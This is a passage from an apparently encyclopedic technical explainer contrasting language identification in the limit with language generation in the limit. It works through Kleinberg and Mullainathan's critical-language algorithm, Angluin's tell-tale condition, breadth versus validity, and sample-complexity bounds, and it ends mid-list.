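# Language generation in the limit versus identification in the limit

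## Two learning games: naming a language and generating from it

Language identification in the limit and language generation in the limit are two mathematical models of learning from examples. In both, a learner receives strings from an unknown language one at a time, and knows only that the language is on a given list of candidates. Identification requires the learner to work out which candidate it is, while generation only requires it to produce new strings that belong to the language. E. Mark Gold introduced identification in 1967, partly to study how children learn to speak, and showed that learners fail at it even for quite simple lists. Dana Angluin determined in 1980 exactly which lists allow it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) introduced generation in *Language Generation in the Limit*. They changed only the learner's task in Gold's set-up, and proved that a learner can then succeed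 for every countable list, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

### The rules both games share

A language in this theory is a set of strings, with no grammar or meaning attached. The set of all grammatical English sentences is a language, and so is the set of even numbers, since any countable set of items can stand in for strings and integers make for shorter examples.

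The game starts from a collection of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …. For any string w and any index i, the learner can find out whether w belongs to Lᵢ by making a membership query. Both assumptions, that the collection is countable and that the learner can make membership queries, are mild. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) point out in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that there are only countably many languages that context-free grammars generate or Turing machines decide, and that each of them comes with a way to answer membership queries.

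Before the first step, an adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target language K. It then shows the learner one string of K per step, in any order and with as many repeats as it likes, but every string of K must appear at some finite step. If K is the set of positive integers, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … obeys this rule. Showing all the even numbers before any odd ones breaks it, because the odd numbers would never appear. A sequence that obeys the rule is an enumeration of K, and Sₜ is the set of strings shown by step t.

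The learner gets no other information. It never sees strings labeled as outside K, and it is not told whether its outputs are correct. It also cannot ask whether a string belongs to K, because a membership query requires a language's index and the learner does not know K's index.

### What the learner must do in each game

The two games differ only in what the learner outputs and in the standard for that output.

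| | Identification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| The learner sees at step t | the examples Sₜ | the examples Sₜ |
| The learner outputs | an index i, its guess at the target | a string a, its guess at an unseen member of the target |
| The learner succeeds if, from some finite step t* on, | Lᵢ = K at every step | a belongs to K and not to Sₜ at every step |

A collection of languages is identifiable in the limit if a single learner succeeds for every target in the collection and every enumeration of that target. Generation in the limit is defined correspondingly. Requiring a single learner matters because, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) note in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, any one language on its own is trivial to learn, since a learner that always names it is always right.

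The words "in the limit" refer to the step t*, which must exist but may come arbitrarily late. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with a collection of two languages, one containing all strings and the other only those of even length. A learner can identify either language by guessing "even length" until a string of odd length appears and "all strings" from then on. But if the target is all strings, an adversary can withhold the odd-length ones for any finite number of steps, and the guess stays wrong until one appears, so no number of examples fixed in advance is enough. The learner is also never told that it has passed t*. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, treat the ability to tell from the examples that the current output is valid as a separate, stronger requirement, which cannot be met for some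 collections.

The definitions vary slightly between papers. Gold required the learner to settle on one index, while Kleinberg and Mullainathan let it keep switching between indices as long as each names K, which is possible because a list may contain the same language twice. In many later papers on generation, the learner outputs an infinite set of strings at each step instead of a single string. The impossibility proof below does not depend on these differences.

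Generation makes sense only if the languages are infinite. If K had ten strings, the adversary would eventually show all ten, and there would be no unseen string left to produce. So every language from here on is infinite unless stated otherwise.

Gold's framework allowed finite languages, and identification is easy when every language in the collection is finite. The learner guesses that the target consists of exactly the strings seen so far, and this guess is correct from the moment the last new string appears. But Gold proved that no learner can identify a collection containing all finite languages and at least one infinite language. This rules out identifying the regular languages (those that a finite automaton, the simplest kind of computing machine, can recognise) and the context-free languages, since both classes contain every finite language and some infinite ones. The argument relies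 on finite languages, however, and the generation game cannot be played on those. A fair comparison of the two games therefore needs a collection of infinite languages on which identification still fails.

### Why identification fails

Kleinberg and Mullainathan use arithmetic progressions of integers, adapting an older argument. For an integer a and a positive integer b, let P(a, b) be the one-sided progression a, a + b, a + 2b, … and let Q(a, b) be the two-sided progression that also includes a − b, a − 2b, …. For example, P(0, 1) is all integers from 0 up, P(−3, 1) is all integers from −3 up, and Q(0, 1) is all integers. The collection consists of every P(a, b) and every Q(a, b).

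Suppose some learner could identify every language in this collection. The adversary defeats it in stages.

1. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3, … in order and waits for the learner to guess P(0, 1). The guess has to come at some point. If it never came, the adversary could carry on forever, and would then have enumerated P(0, 1) in full without the learner ever naming it.
2. As soon as the learner guesses P(0, 1), the adversary stops climbing. It has shown the integers from 0 up to some number j. Now it shows −1, and then resumes with j + 1, j + 2, … until the learner guesses P(−1, 1). Again the guess must come, because the numbers shown so far, continued in this way forever, would make up a complete enumeration of P(−1, 1).
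3. The adversary then shows −2, resumes the climb, and waits for P(−2, 1). It continues in the same manner without end, adding one new number at the bottom and at least one at the top in every stage.

The table shows a possible run. The stage lengths are made up for illustration, and the actual lengths depend on the learner.

| Stage | New numbers shown | Guess that ends the stage | All numbers shown so far |
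|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | P(0, 1) | 0 to 3 |
| 1 | −1, 4, 5 | P(−1, 1) | −1 to 5 |
| 2 | −2, 6, 7, 8, 9 | P(−2, 1) | −2 to 9 |
| 3 | −3, 10 | P(−3, 1) | −3 to 10 |

Every stage ends after finitely many steps, so there are infinitely many stages, and the interval of numbers shown grows without bound in both directions. The adversary therefore shows every integer eventually, which makes its sequence a valid enumeration of Q(0, 1), the set of all integers. But at the end of each stage the learner guessed a one-sided progression, which is wrong. It made infinitely many wrong guesses, so there is no step after which all its guesses are right. This contradicts the assumption that it could identify every language in the collection.

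If the learner follows a fixed rule, the adversary does not have to choose its target as the game unfolds. It can work out all of the learner's responses beforehand, pick Q(0, 1) at the start and prepare the whole enumeration. The argument applies to any rule that maps finite sets of examples to guesses, including rules that no computer could carry out.

A learner that guesses Q(0, 1) early and sticks to it fails on the one-sided targets. If the target is P(−3, 1), every example the adversary shows also belongs to Q(0, 1), so no example ever contradicts the guess. Kalavasis and colleagues call this over-generalization. A learner that sees only members of the target gets no signal when its guess is too large. A cautious learner avoids this error by preferring small candidates, but the staged adversary is built to exploit that preference.

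### Why generation succeeds on the same collection

Generating from the same collection is easy. Once the learner has seen two integers i and j, with i < j, it can safely produce i + 2(j − i), i + 3(j − i), i + 4(j − i) and so on, skipping any number the adversary has already shown.

The reason is that any progression containing both i and j has a step d that divides j − i, since one gets from i to j by whole steps of d. Moving up from j by another j − i is again a whole number of steps, and progressions of both kinds continue upwards forever. So the progression also contains i + 2(j − i) and, by the same reasoning, i + 3(j − i), i + 4(j − i) and so on. With the examples 7 and 19, the target might be P(7, 12), P(1, 6), the odd numbers or all the integers. The learner cannot tell which, but all of them contain 31, 43 and 55.

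Only finitely many numbers have appeared at any step, and the progression P(i, j − i) is infinite, so the learner always has an unseen number to produce. It makes no mistakes from the second distinct example on. The adversary in the previous proof opens with 0 and 1, so the learner produces unseen non-negative integers and is right at every step from then on, while the identifier facing the same sequence is wrong infinitely often.

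A candidate language is consistent if it contains every example seen so far, and the closure of the examples is the set of strings that belong to every consistent candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that if the closure contains an unseen string, the learner can generate it without deciding among the consistent candidates, because the string is valid whichever of them is the target. They compare this to generating points from a hidden convex region in the plane. A finite number of points from the region does not determine its boundary, but the region must contain their convex hull, the smallest convex shape around them, so the learner can pick as many new points as it likes from inside the hull.

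Arithmetic progressions are an easy case because two examples already give an infinite closure. In other collections, the closure may contain nothing beyond the examples, so proving the general theorem for countable collections takes another idea.

### Which collections allow identification

A collection can be identified in the limit exactly when it satisfies Angluin's condition. The condition requires every language L in the collection to have a finite subset T, called its tell-tale, such that no candidate containing T lies properly inside L. Once all of T has appeared, guessing L cannot over-generalize, because no candidate properly inside L fits the examples. The one-sided progression P(a, b) has the tell-tale {a, a + b}, because a candidate inside P(a, b) cannot extend below a, and if it contains both a and a + b it must contain all the rest. The two-sided progression Q(0, 1) has no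 tell-tale, because for any finite set T of integers with smallest member m, P(m, 1) contains T and lies properly inside Q(0, 1).

If the learner has a tell-tale for every language on the list, a simple rule identifies the target K. At each step, the learner guesses the first language on the list that is consistent and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Suppose a wrong candidate L comes before K. If K has a string outside L, the adversary eventually shows that string and L is no longer consistent. Otherwise, K lies properly inside L, and the tell-tale of L must include a string outside K, because the condition forbids any smaller candidate that contains the whole tell-tale. The adversary never shows that string, so the learner never guesses L. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so after some step none of them is a possible guess, the tell-tale of K has appeared, and the learner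 names K forever.

Conversely, if some language L has no tell-tale, the adversary can use the same strategy as in the integer example. After it has shown any finite set of strings from L, some candidate language that is a proper subset of L contains them all. The adversary enumerates that candidate until the learner names it, then shows the next string of L that it has not yet shown and looks for a new candidate of the same kind.

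If computability is set aside, as Mansouri and colleagues do, a countable collection is identifiable exactly when each of its languages has a tell-tale. Gold required the learner to be a computer program, and for such learners Angluin's theorem gives a stricter condition. As stated in *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026), the theorem applies to lists of languages with a uniform procedure for deciding membership. A program can identify the languages in such a list if and only if some effective procedure, given an index i, enumerates a tell-tale for Lᵢ. As *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) also notes, every language in a collection can have a tell-tale and the collection can still be unidentifiable by any algorithm, because no program can find the tell-tales.

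Every finite collection is identifiable. So are Angluin's pattern languages, each of which consists of the strings one gets from a fixed pattern of letters and variables by replacing the variables with non-empty strings. But a small change in a definition can make a collection unidentifiable. Lange and colleagues describe a restricted kind of regular expression that Angluin studied, built only from letters and repeatable blocks. If every block has to occur at least once, the collection is identifiable, essentially because a given string can come from only finitely many of the languages, since an expression with more letters than the string could not produce it. If blocks may also be left out, no learner can identify the collection when the alphabet has at least two letters. Allowing variables to be replaced by the empty string also makes the pattern languages unidentifiable for alphabets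 of several sizes, which Daniel Reidenbach proved after the question had been open for many years.

Researchers have also tried relaxing the task of identification. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) lists several attempts. In one, by Charikar and colleagues, the learner names a short list of candidates and succeeds if the target is among them. Peng and colleagues instead give the learner traces of the computation by which a machine accepts each string. These traces make identification possible across the whole Chomsky hierarchy, the standard series of increasingly broad language classes that begins with the regular languages.

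### Identification when every string comes with a label

Gold also studied a more informative source of data, in which the adversary goes through all strings and labels each one as in or out of K. With such data, a learner that can make membership queries identifies every countable collection. At each step, the learner guesses the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate before K differs from K on at least one string, and when that string arrives, its label contradicts the candidate and the learner drops it permanently. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so the learner eventually reaches K and stays there, because no label contradicts it.

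The same rule fails when the examples are unlabelled. Suppose the target is P(−3, 1) and the learner is currently guessing Q(0, 1). The two languages differ only on −4, −5 and so on, all of which lie outside the target. In the labelled game, −4 eventually arrives with the label "out" and the learner drops its guess, but in the original game −4 never arrives, so the learner keeps its wrong guess. Identification fails entirely because the learner gets no negative examples. A learner can generate correctly without them, and for generation they matter mainly for how much of the language it can produce.

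### Validity and breadth

The definition of generation requires only validity, meaning that from some step on, every output is a string in the target language. An output outside the target counts as a hallucination, by analogy with language models that produce plausible falsehoods. The definition does not require breadth, which is how much of the target the learner can produce. Kalavasis and colleagues give the extreme example of a language model that never hallucinates but is useless because it only outputs the sentence "I am a language model". The formal game excludes that model because outputs must be unseen strings, but a learner can still satisfy the definition while ignoring most of the language. A severe lack of breadth is called mode collapse, a term from research on image generators that keep producing a few kinds of picture.

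The integers show how the two goals conflict. Suppose the target is Q(0, 1) and the first two examples are 0 and 1. A learner that keeps generating from P(0, 1) never produces a negative number. It could do better by starting its progression at the smallest number seen so far, which would extend its range downwards as the adversary reveals smaller numbers. But at every step it would still miss infinitely many negative integers, which it cannot safely include because the target might be a one-sided progression that begins at the smallest number shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm gives up breadth in a similar way, and may generate from sparser and sparser parts of the target as the examples accumulate.

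## How a learner generates correctly without knowing the language

With arithmetic progressions, two examples are enough to guarantee that infinitely many new strings belong to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem also covers collections in which no number of examples guarantees even one new string. Their algorithm is easier to follow after considering two simpler methods that fall short: producing only guaranteed strings, and trying the candidate languages one after another.

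### When the examples guarantee no new string

In some collections the closure, the set of strings common to all consistent candidates, never contains an unseen string. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct such a collection by adding noise to the arithmetic progressions. For every one-sided progression P(a, b) and every finite set V of integers, the collection contains the language L(a, b, V), which is the progression together with the numbers in V. The collection is still countable because there are only countably many finite sets of integers.

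For any integer j that the adversary has not yet shown, the language L(j + 1, 1, Sₜ) consists of the examples so far and all integers above j. This language is on the list and consistent, but it does not contain j, so j is not in the closure. Since this holds for every unseen integer, the closure contains only the examples. If the examples are 7, 19 and 31, a pure progression would have to contain 43. Here, though, all three examples may be stray numbers, and the target may consist of 7, 19, 31 and every integer from 44 up.

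A learner can still generate from this collection. At each step it takes the two largest examples so far, i and j, with i < j, and outputs j + (j − i). Since V is finite, the adversary must eventually show two members of the progression that are larger than everything in V. From then on, the two largest examples both come from the progression, so their difference is a multiple of its step b. The output is therefore in the progression, and it is unseen because it is larger than every example.

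This learner makes only finitely many errors, even though every string it outputs is missing from some consistent candidate and is therefore outside the closure. The rule of taking the two largest examples is specific to noisy progressions, but a general algorithm must also produce strings that the examples do not guarantee and still be wrong only finitely often. The exception is a finite collection, for which Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the closure becomes infinite after a fixed number of distinct examples.

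### Why trying the candidates in order fails

Let z be the position of the target K on the list. A learner could start with L₁ and generate from it until some example falls outside L₁, then move on to L₂, and so on. If it ever reached position z, it would stay there, and all its later outputs would be valid.

But if a candidate before K properly contains K, the learner over-generalizes. It stays with the larger candidate forever and may keep producing strings outside K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that this is expected, because a learner that always reached K in this way would identify it, which is impossible in general.

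The learner would do better to prefer small candidates, because if one consistent candidate lies inside another, generating from the smaller one is at least as safe. This suggests looking for a minimal consistent candidate, meaning one that properly contains no other consistent candidate.

No consistent candidate among the noisy progressions is minimal. For any consistent L(a, b, V), starting the progression later and keeping the examples as the stray numbers gives a smaller consistent language, and this step can be repeated indefinitely.

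Even when a minimal consistent candidate exists, it may be useless. Let L₁ be the even positive integers, and for i ≥ 2 let Lᵢ consist of 2, 4, …, 2i and all the odd positive integers. Suppose the target is L₁ and the adversary shows 2, 4, 6, … in order. At every step t ≥ 2, Lₜ is a minimal consistent candidate, but its only unseen members are odd, so a learner that generates from Lₜ is wrong every time. Generating only numbers that are in both L₁ and Lₜ does not help, because the adversary has already shown all of them.

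### Critical languages

Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve these problems by comparing each candidate only with those that precede it on the list. A candidate Lₙ is critical at step t if it is consistent with the examples Sₜ and lies inside every consistent candidate that precedes it. ("Inside" allows the two to be equal.)

In the example with the even numbers, L₁ is critical because it is consistent and no candidate precedes it. None of the others is a subset of L₁, so none of them is critical. A learner that generates from critical languages therefore ignores the misleading minimal candidates and keeps generating even numbers.

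The first consistent candidate on a list is always critical. Since K is always consistent, every step has at least one critical language, even in collections without a minimal consistent candidate. A critical language stays critical until an example contradicts it, because new examples can only remove candidates from the comparison.

The critical languages, taken in list order, form a chain in which each contains the next. If Lᵢ and Lⱼ are both critical and i < j, then Lᵢ is a consistent candidate that precedes Lⱼ, so by the definition of critical, Lⱼ lies inside Lᵢ.

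The target K becomes critical at some finite step and remains so. To see why, consider the z − 1 candidates that precede it.

- Some of them contain all of K. They cannot prevent K from being critical, since K lies inside them.
- Each of the others lacks at least one string of K. The adversary has to show that string at some finite step, and from then on the candidate is inconsistent.

Only finitely many candidates before K fail to contain K, so by some step t₀ the examples have contradicted all of them. From t₀ on, every consistent candidate before K contains K, as the definition requires. If the list contains K more than once, the argument applies to each copy, though t₀ may differ.

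### The algorithm and its proof

At step t, the learner considers only the first t candidates, L₁ to Lₜ. It finds the last critical language among them and produces the first unseen member of that language in some fixed listing of all strings. If none of the first t candidates is consistent, it produces an arbitrary string.

Let t* be the larger of z and t₀. From step t* on, K is among the candidates the learner considers, and K is critical. The last critical language is therefore either K or a later one on the list. In both cases it is a subset of K, because the critical languages are nested. Its unseen members are then unseen members of K, and some always remain because the language is infinite. So every output from step t* on is correct, which proves the theorem.

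The learner does not need to know z, t₀, t* or K's position in the chain of critical languages. The last of these separates generation from identification, because an identifier must stop exactly at K and cannot tell from the examples where K is. A generator can go past K and still produce only valid strings, since every language further down the chain is a subset of K. The only drawback is that it misses some strings of K.

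*Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a critical language to lie inside the earlier critical languages, whereas the original definition requires it to lie inside all earlier consistent ones. Suppose the list begins with the multiples of 3, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 9, and the only example is 18. The multiples of 9 are critical under the newer definition but not under the original one, because they do not lie inside the multiples of 2. The proof works with either definition. The advantage of the newer one is that the learner changes its current language only when an example contradicts that language or a newly considered candidate is critical, as long as the learner does not reduce the number of candidates it considers.

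### A worked example

Consider a list of five languages:

- L₁: all positive integers
- L₂: the multiples of 3
- L₃: the multiples of 2
- L₄: the multiples of 4
- L₅: the multiples of 8

The target is L₃, and the adversary begins with 12, 24, 8, 16 and 2. The table shows the learner's first five steps.

| Step | New example | Critical languages among the first t | Output | In the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
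| 1 | 12 | L₁ | 1 | no |
| 2 | 24 | L₁, L₂ | 3 | no |
| 3 | 8 | L₁, L₃ | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 16 | L₁, L₃, L₄ | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | L₁, L₃ | 4 | yes |

At step 1 the learner considers only L₁ and produces the smallest unseen member of L₁, which is 1. At step 2 both examples are multiples of 3, so L₂ is consistent with them. L₂ is also a subset of L₁, which makes it the last critical language, so the learner produces 3. Both outputs are invalid because the learner has not yet reached the target on its list.

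The example 8 contradicts L₂. Until then L₃ was not critical, because L₂ came before L₃, was consistent and did not contain L₃. So t₀ is 3 in this run. Since z is also 3, the proof guarantees valid outputs from step 3 on.

The output 2 at step 3 is valid, but the examples did not guarantee it. L₄ also contains 12, 24 and 8, and 2 would have been an error if L₄ had been the target. At that step the learner considered only the first three candidates, which did not include L₄.

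At step 4 the learner considers L₄, which is consistent and lies inside L₃. It now generates from a strict subset of the target. Its output 4 is valid, but while using L₄ it cannot produce 6, 10 or any other even number that is not a multiple of 4. When the number 2 then appears as an example, it contradicts L₄, and the learner returns to L₃. L₅ never becomes critical because it does not contain 12.

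The learner produces 4 twice because the rule excludes only strings that the adversary has shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the rule is easy to modify so that it also excludes the learner's own earlier outputs.

On a list this short, using the closure would produce fewer errors than using critical languages. After the example 12, the consistent candidates are L₁ to L₄, which have the multiples of 12 in common. A learner that always produced the smallest unseen member of the closure would output 24, 36, 4, 4 and 4, all valid. Critical languages are useful despite the extra errors because they also work on lists where the closure contains no unseen string.

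The number of errors also depends on the order of the candidates. If the multiples of 2 came first on the list, the learner would make no errors with this target, because every critical language would be a subset of the first one. But only one language can come first, and the learner does not know which one the adversary will choose.

### Using membership queries alone

To find the critical languages, the learner has to know whether one infinite language is a subset of another. It can rule this out by finding one string in Lᵢ that is not in Lⱼ, but confirming that Lᵢ is a subset of Lⱼ would take infinitely many membership queries. So far the argument proves only that a suitable function from examples to outputs exists, not that a program can compute it.

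Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid the problem by comparing only finite parts of the languages. Let u₁, u₂, u₃, … be a list of all strings, and let Lᵢ[m] be the set of members of Lᵢ among the first m strings. The learner can check whether Lᵢ[m] lies inside Lⱼ[m] with at most 2m membership queries, two for each string. They call a consistent candidate Lₙ (t, m)-critical if Lₙ[m] lies inside Lᵢ for every consistent Lᵢ that precedes it. This is the condition for being critical, applied only to the first m strings.

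A language that is critical also looks critical up to every m, so from step t₀ on, the target K passes the test no matter how large m is. Candidates that look critical up to m are still nested, with the first m strings of each later one contained in those of each earlier one. Increasing m can only remove candidates. If Lₙ looks critical up to 100, it also looks critical up to 50, but it may stop looking critical at 101.

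At step t, the learner searches as follows.

1. It starts with an m that covers every example so far and is at least as large as the m at which the previous step ended.
2. It increases m by one, makes the necessary membership queries for L₁ to Lₜ, and finds the last candidate that still looks critical.
3. If that candidate has an unseen member among the first m strings, the learner produces the smallest one and the step ends. Otherwise it returns to the second instruction.

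If none of the first t candidates is consistent, the learner skips the search and produces an arbitrary string.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan include a run in which the learner changes candidates during a search. By step 5 the adversary has shown strings 2, 5, 8, 10 and 12. L₅ looks critical up to that point, so the learner searches it for an unseen string. String 13 is not in L₅. String 14 is, but it is not in L₃, an earlier consistent language, so L₅ no longer looks critical. The learner switches to L₃ without producing string 14 and finds string 15 there.

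These switches must end, because candidates only drop out as m increases, so each switch moves the learner to an earlier position on the list. It starts no later than position t, so it can switch at most t − 1 times. It always has a candidate, because the first consistent language always looks critical. After the last switch, the learner is searching a single infinite language of which the adversary has shown only finitely many strings, so it eventually finds an unseen member to output.

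The proof that the outputs become valid is almost the same as before. From step t* on, K is one of the candidates that look critical, and the learner uses either K or a later candidate Lₙ. In the second case, Lₙ[m] lies inside K[m] because of the nesting. The output is one of the first m strings and belongs to the language the learner uses, so it also belongs to K.

Lₙ does not have to lie inside K for this to work. It may contain invalid strings beyond the first m, but the learner has not looked that far and cannot produce them yet. If a later search reaches such a string, the learner discovers that Lₙ does not lie inside K[m] and switches to another language before producing it. The learner can therefore be right at every step even though it sometimes uses a language that is not a subset of the target.

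This completes the main theorem. A single algorithm, using only ordinary computation and membership queries, generates in the limit from every countable collection of infinite languages. Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, formalized the whole-language and membership-query versions of the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also extend the algorithm to outputs that must continue a given prompt, under a condition on the prompts. The theorem establishes computability but not feasibility, and *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (2026) proves that the number of examples required can be infeasible even for regular languages.

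### Why the output keeps narrowing

In the worked example, the learner went past the target to L₄ but returned as soon as the adversary showed 2. On an infinite list, there may always be a smaller candidate further down.

Cai and colleagues give an example in which this ruins the learner's coverage. Let Lᵢ consist of the integers from 1 to i and all integers from 2ⁱ up. Then L₁ is the set of all positive integers, L₂ lacks only 3, L₃ lacks 4 to 7, and L₄ lacks 5 to 15. The target is L₁, and the adversary shows 1, 2, 3 and so on in order.

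At step t, the learner has seen the numbers from 1 to t. Of the first t candidates, only L₁ and Lₜ contain them all, since each candidate in between lacks the number right after its initial run. Lₜ is a subset of L₁, so it is the last critical language. Its smallest unseen member is 2ᵗ, so the learner produces 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. Every output is valid, but the learner's share of the target tends to zero, as it produces only nine of the first 1,000 positive integers and nineteen of the first million.

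In this example each Lₜ is still nearly the whole target, because it lacks only finitely many numbers. The output is sparse because the learner produces one string from each candidate before moving on. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, point out that the candidates can also become sparser and sparser. This happens if L₁ stays the same and every later Lᵢ consists of the numbers from 1 to i and the multiples of 2ⁱ. The learner again moves to Lₜ at step t, so by step 10 it is using a language that contains, in the long run, only one in every 1,024 positive integers.

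The learner cannot avoid this by settling on a candidate early, because if it never looked beyond L₁₀₀, it could fail when the target was L₁₀₁. Moving back up the chain is also risky, because a larger critical language may contain strings outside K. Kleinberg and Wei describe the algorithm as "forever uncertain" about whether its current language already lies inside the target, so it keeps moving down the chain.

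Moving down more slowly does not prevent the collapse. If the number of candidates the learner considers grows like the logarithm of t, for instance, its outputs still become valid. But Cai and colleagues note that for any such fixed schedule, one can construct a similar example in which the learner's share of the target tends to zero. Their learner avoids this by adjusting its pace during the run. It considers another candidate only after its current language has remained unchanged for a long time, and when an example contradicts that language, it goes back up the old chain to the last critical language that still fits.

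The narrowing eventually stops if the target K has a tell-tale, which in Angluin's condition is a finite subset of K that no candidate properly inside K contains. Velegkas's *Trade-Offs Between Hallucinations and Mode Collapse in Language Generation* explains why. Once the adversary has shown the whole tell-tale, no consistent candidate lies properly inside K. Any critical language after K must lie inside K, so it can only be another copy of K. From some step on, a learner that compares whole languages therefore generates from K. In the example with the powers of two, the set of all positive integers has no tell-tale, because every finite subset is also contained in infinitely many of the smaller candidates.

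Early in a run, the learner's current language may be too large, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. They compare its later narrowing to mode collapse.

### Why the learner never finds out that its errors have ended

The proof guarantees valid outputs from step t* onward. This step depends on the position of K and on the order in which the adversary shows the strings, and the learner knows neither.

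The examples prove an output valid only if it is in the closure. For the noisy progressions, the closure never contains an unseen string, and the same is true in the powers-of-two example from the second step on. At step 3 of that example, the learner has seen 1, 2 and 3 and correctly produces 8. But L₇, which consists of 1 to 7 and all numbers from 128 up, also fits the three examples and does not contain 8. The learner is right every time, but whatever unseen number it chooses, at this step or any later one, some consistent candidate lacks that number, so the examples never prove the output valid.

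A learner may have to keep changing its output even after its errors have ended. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, studied learners that output an infinite set of strings at each step. They call a learner stable if its output set eventually stops changing, and they showed that no learner can be both stable and eventually valid for every countable collection.

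Velegkas sketches a proof with a simple collection, which contains the set of all positive integers and, for every i, that set with i removed. The adversary starts by listing 2, 3, 4 and so on, as if the target lacked 1. To be valid for that target, the learner must at some point output an infinite set without 1. Because this set is infinite, it contains some number i larger than everything the adversary has shown.

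The adversary now acts as if the target lacked i. It continues upwards, and when it reaches i, it shows 1 instead and goes on with i + 1. To be valid for this target, the learner must eventually remove i from its output set. Once the learner does so, the adversary chooses a new number from the learner's current set, again larger than everything shown so far. When the adversary reaches that number, it shows i in its place and continues in the same way.

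If the learner ever fails to respond, the adversary continues its current plan forever, and the learner fails on a target from the collection. If the learner always responds, the adversary eventually shows every number it has skipped, so the target is the set of all positive integers and the learner has changed its output set infinitely often. As Velegkas notes, a learner that succeeds on every countable collection therefore cannot in general know that it is generating correctly, because if it knew its current set was valid, it could stop changing it.

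## How many examples and errors it takes, and where generation fails

The theorem for countable collections guarantees that a learner eventually stops making errors, but it does not bound how many examples this takes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own algorithm has no such bound even for a collection of two languages. Let L₁ be the even positive integers and L₂ the multiples of 3. Suppose the target is L₂ and the adversary begins with 6, 12, 18 and so on. L₂ is not critical because it is not a subset of L₁, so the algorithm keeps generating from L₁ and outputs 2, which is not in L₂, at every step. Its errors end only when the adversary shows an odd number, which it can delay for any number of examples. A learner that outputs unseen multiples of 6 instead makes no errors, whichever language is the target.

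### Three guarantees

In *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) distinguish three guarantees, which differ in what the number of examples before the last error may depend on.

| Guarantee | The number of distinct examples that ends the errors may depend on |
|---|---|
| Uniform generation | the collection |
| Non-uniform generation | the collection and the target |
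| Generation in the limit | the collection, the target and the order of the examples |

Only distinct examples count, because otherwise the adversary could delay the learner by repeating one string. For the two stronger guarantees, the adversary does not have to enumerate the whole target language, and the bound must hold for any sequence of strings from it.

The noisy arithmetic progressions illustrate the difference between the two stronger guarantees. The learner for that collection continues the pattern of the two largest examples, so its output is correct once both lie above all the stray numbers. If the target consists of 7, 19, 31 and every integer from 44 up, only three members lie below 44, so any five distinct examples include at least two from 44 up, and the learner is correct from then on, whatever the order. A target with a hundred stray numbers may need 102 examples, and there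 is no upper limit on the number of strays. The number of examples this learner needs is bounded for each target, but no single bound covers the whole collection.

### The exact bound for a finite collection

For a finite collection of candidate languages, let d be the size of the largest finite set formed by intersecting some of the candidates, or 0 if every such intersection is infinite. Then d + 1 distinct examples are enough for generation, whatever the target language.

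After d + 1 distinct examples, the closure contains at least those d + 1 strings. The closure is the intersection of the consistent candidates, and any finite intersection of candidates has at most d members. The closure must therefore be infinite, so the learner can safely output any unseen string from it.

No learner can guarantee a correct output after seeing only d distinct examples. The adversary picks a group of candidate languages whose intersection is a finite set F of size d, and shows the learner exactly the strings in F. Any unseen string the learner outputs lies outside F, so at least one language in the group does not contain it. The adversary makes that language the target, so the output is wrong.

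Suppose the collection has two languages: L₁, which contains 1, 3, 5 and all the even positive integers, and L₂, which contains all the odd positive integers. Their intersection is {1, 3, 5}, so d is 3 and the bound is 4. If the adversary starts with 1 and 3, the learner can safely output 5. Once the adversary has also shown 5, the languages have no unseen string in common, so an output of 2 is wrong if the target is L₂, and an output of 7 is wrong if it is L₁. The fourth distinct example rules out one of the languages. An adversary that starts with 8 reveals the target immediately, but the bound has to cover the worst order.

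Both halves of this argument extend to infinite collections. Li, Raman and Tewari define the closure dimension of a collection as the size of the largest set of examples whose closure is finite, which equals d for a finite collection. They prove that a collection allows uniform generation if and only if its closure dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, then for any proposed bound there is a larger set of examples with a finite closure, and the adversary can show that whole closure and force an error.

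| Collection | Closure dimension | Distinct examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| All languages that contain every negative integer | 0 | 1 |
| Arithmetic progressions, one-sided and two-sided | 1 | 2 |
| "Even numbers plus 1, 3, 5" and "odd numbers" | 3 | 4 |
| Noisy arithmetic progressions | infinite | no uniform bound |

The size of a collection does not determine whether uniform generation is possible. The collection in the first row is uncountable, since a language in it may contain any set of positive integers, but it can be generated uniformly because unseen negative integers are always valid. The collection of noisy progressions is countable, but the closure of any finite set of examples is just that set, so no learner can have a uniform bound on the number of examples it needs.

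### A bound for every target in a countable collection

Li, Raman and Tewari also show that a collection allows non-uniform generation exactly when it is the union of a growing sequence of collections C₁ ⊆ C₂ ⊆ …, each with finite closure dimension. After seeing n distinct examples, a learner can choose the largest k ≤ n for which Cₖ has closure dimension below n, and generate from the closure of the examples within Cₖ. If the target belongs to Cⱼ, the learner makes no more errors once n exceeds both j and the closure dimension of Cⱼ.

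Every countable collection has this form, because Cₙ can be the first n candidates, and finite collections have finite dimension. So every countable collection allows non-uniform generation, which strengthens Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) proved this independently in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, using a greedy algorithm. At step t, their learner does the following:

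1. It starts with the set I of all strings.
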